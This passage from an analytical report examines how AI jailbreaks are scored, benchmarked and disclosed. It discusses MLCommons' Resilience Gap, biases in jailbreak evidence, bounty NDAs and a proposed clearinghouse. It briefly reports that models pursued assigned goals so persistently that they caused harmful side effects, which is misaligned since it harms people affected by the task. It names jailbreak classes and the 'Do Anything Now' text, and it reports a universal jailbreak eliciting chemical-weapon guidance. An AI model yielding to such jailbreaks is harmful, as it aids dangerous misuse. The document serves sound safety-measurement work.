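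One drawback of adding the scores is that a public, easy and broad jailbreak with a small gain can have the same total as a narrow, secret one that gives experts a dangerous new ability. Raters can raise a level to deal with some of these cases, but this relies on their judgement. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of scoring software flaws. Security teams use several systems side by side for such flaws: CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Anthropic's scale, by contrast, combines severity and likelihood in one number.

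Any technique in an open-source framework is public, so it gets the full score for discoverability. FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks measured breadth, and its cost estimates give some indication of how easily an attacker could find one, but neither measured the gain over existing tools.

### The MLCommons comparison

A severity rating describes one jailbreak, whereas the industry consortium MLCommons measures how much a whole system's safety declines under attack. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the method. Testers first measure the system's safety without attacks, using the AILuminate v1.0 benchmark for text models and the Multimodal Safety Test Suite for models that also take images. They then apply a standard set of jailbreaks, including role-play, misdirection and encoding, and compare the results using the same criteria. In version 0.5 of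 the benchmark, MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap. Version 1.0, released in 2026, keeps this comparison.

Using the same criteria twice removes part of the judge's error. With the formula from the section on judges, and $a_0$ and $a_J$ as the true shares of unsafe replies without and with attacks, the expected gap is

$$\text{measured gap}=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,(a_J-a_0)$$

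The constant share of false positives cancels out in the gap between two success rates. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would report a true gap of 20 percentage points as 17. The false positives may not cancel out if the judge makes different errors on attacked replies, which is likely for encodings and other techniques that change how replies look.

The gap can mislead without the two rates behind it.

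| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies without attack | 2% | 20% |
| Unsafe replies under attack | 22% | 35% |
| Resilience Gap | 20 points | 15 points |

System B has the smaller gap but gives more unsafe replies in both conditions. A system that always gave unsafe replies would have no gap. Comparing the two conditions shows how many of the unsafe replies needed an attack, which a plain ASR does not show. It doesn't show whether those replies would help anyone do harm.

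The result also depends on which attacks are in the standard set. Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026) reports that on 16 February MLCommons released a method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks. MLCommons did so because other organisations can't reliably reproduce existing tests, companies can't easily defend them to auditors and regulators, and the tests' labels change from run to run. A taxonomy makes it easier to see which kinds of attack are missing, but it doesn't show which kinds criminals use.

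### Evidence from actual misuse

The most accessible evidence is jailbreaks that people have posted online. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the "Do Anything Now" text from a study by Shen and colleagues of jailbreaks collected in the wild. The text dates from the launch of ChatGPT, and users could add it to almost any request, from cyberattacks to chemistry. Many framework techniques also put reusable text around a changeable request, partly because people who design attack tests draw on public sources, as FAR.AI did.

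Public collections contain only the attacks people chose to share. Hobbyists have a reason to post an attack to show it off, but criminals who depend on one have a reason to keep it secret, because developers can block attacks they know about. A framework that closely matches such a collection may therefore reflect hobbyists' attacks better than criminals' attacks.

Developers' threat reports cover real misuse, but only what each developer noticed on its own service. Suppose 90% of malicious users rely on gradual, ordinary-looking conversations, which monitoring catches 5% of the time, and 10% use crude templates, which it catches 60% of the time. Templates would then make up 57% of the detected cases. A framework designed to match those cases would concentrate on the attacks that monitoring already catches most often. The reports would also omit misuse of open-weight models on private computers.

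Incident records provide some evidence that serious attackers use jailbreaks. AI Frontiers mentions reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These brief accounts show that such attackers are interested in jailbreaks, but they don't show how much the answers helped or describe the techniques in enough detail to compare them with a framework's. A framework that tests only attacks would also miss incidents that involve no attacker, such as the recent cases Artificial Analysis points to, in which models pursued their assigned goals so persistently that they caused harmful side effects.

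Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, attract skilled people, and experts check the findings. But participation is limited to people who apply, are accepted and agree to the terms, and they work on whatever the programme pays for. Some programmes last only a month or two and cover one kind of attack. A bounty that nobody wins is also weak evidence of safety, since outside experts later broke a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had survived its bounty.

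### Weak channels for disclosure

Better evidence may already exist in private. In an AI Frontiers article published on 3 August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, an AI safety research programme, and Adam Gleave explain why so little of it becomes public.

Many developers have no official route for reporting a jailbreak. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete programmes. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which cover problems like access to other users' accounts. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single response but not describe a technique.

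In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports because a written record could help people sue them later. That motive is plausible, but an understaffed safety team could also leave reports unanswered, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

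Where programmes exist, non-disclosure agreements keep most results private. Participants in Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings. It is unclear whether a participant may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on that company's model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

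Developers also grade the reports, often by criteria they don't publish, and have a reason to give low grades because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest too, because the changes they propose would benefit outside testers like them. Both look for jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers. However, their factual claims about the programmes' terms are easy to check.

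Some secrecy is justified, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. Anthropic's severity scale reflects this by giving confidential techniques a discoverability score of 0. But most of the need for secrecy ends once the jailbreak is fixed, and developers can safely publish totals at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would notify every affected developer, grade all reports by one standard, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre.

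In testimony to the US Congress, the Frontier Model Forum described a mechanism its members use to share information about threats. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test, isn't on that list. The Forum's publications include a February 2026 progress update on this sharing and a May brief on incident reporting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the members use the mechanism.

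Researchers could use a clearinghouse's dated records to test frameworks against real discoveries. For each report, they would run a version of the framework from before the report on the affected model, then count how many of the reported jailbreaks the framework found. If it found 10 of 40, its detection rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. This rate would only show how well the framework finds jailbreaks that cooperative researchers later report, and criminals might use other techniques.
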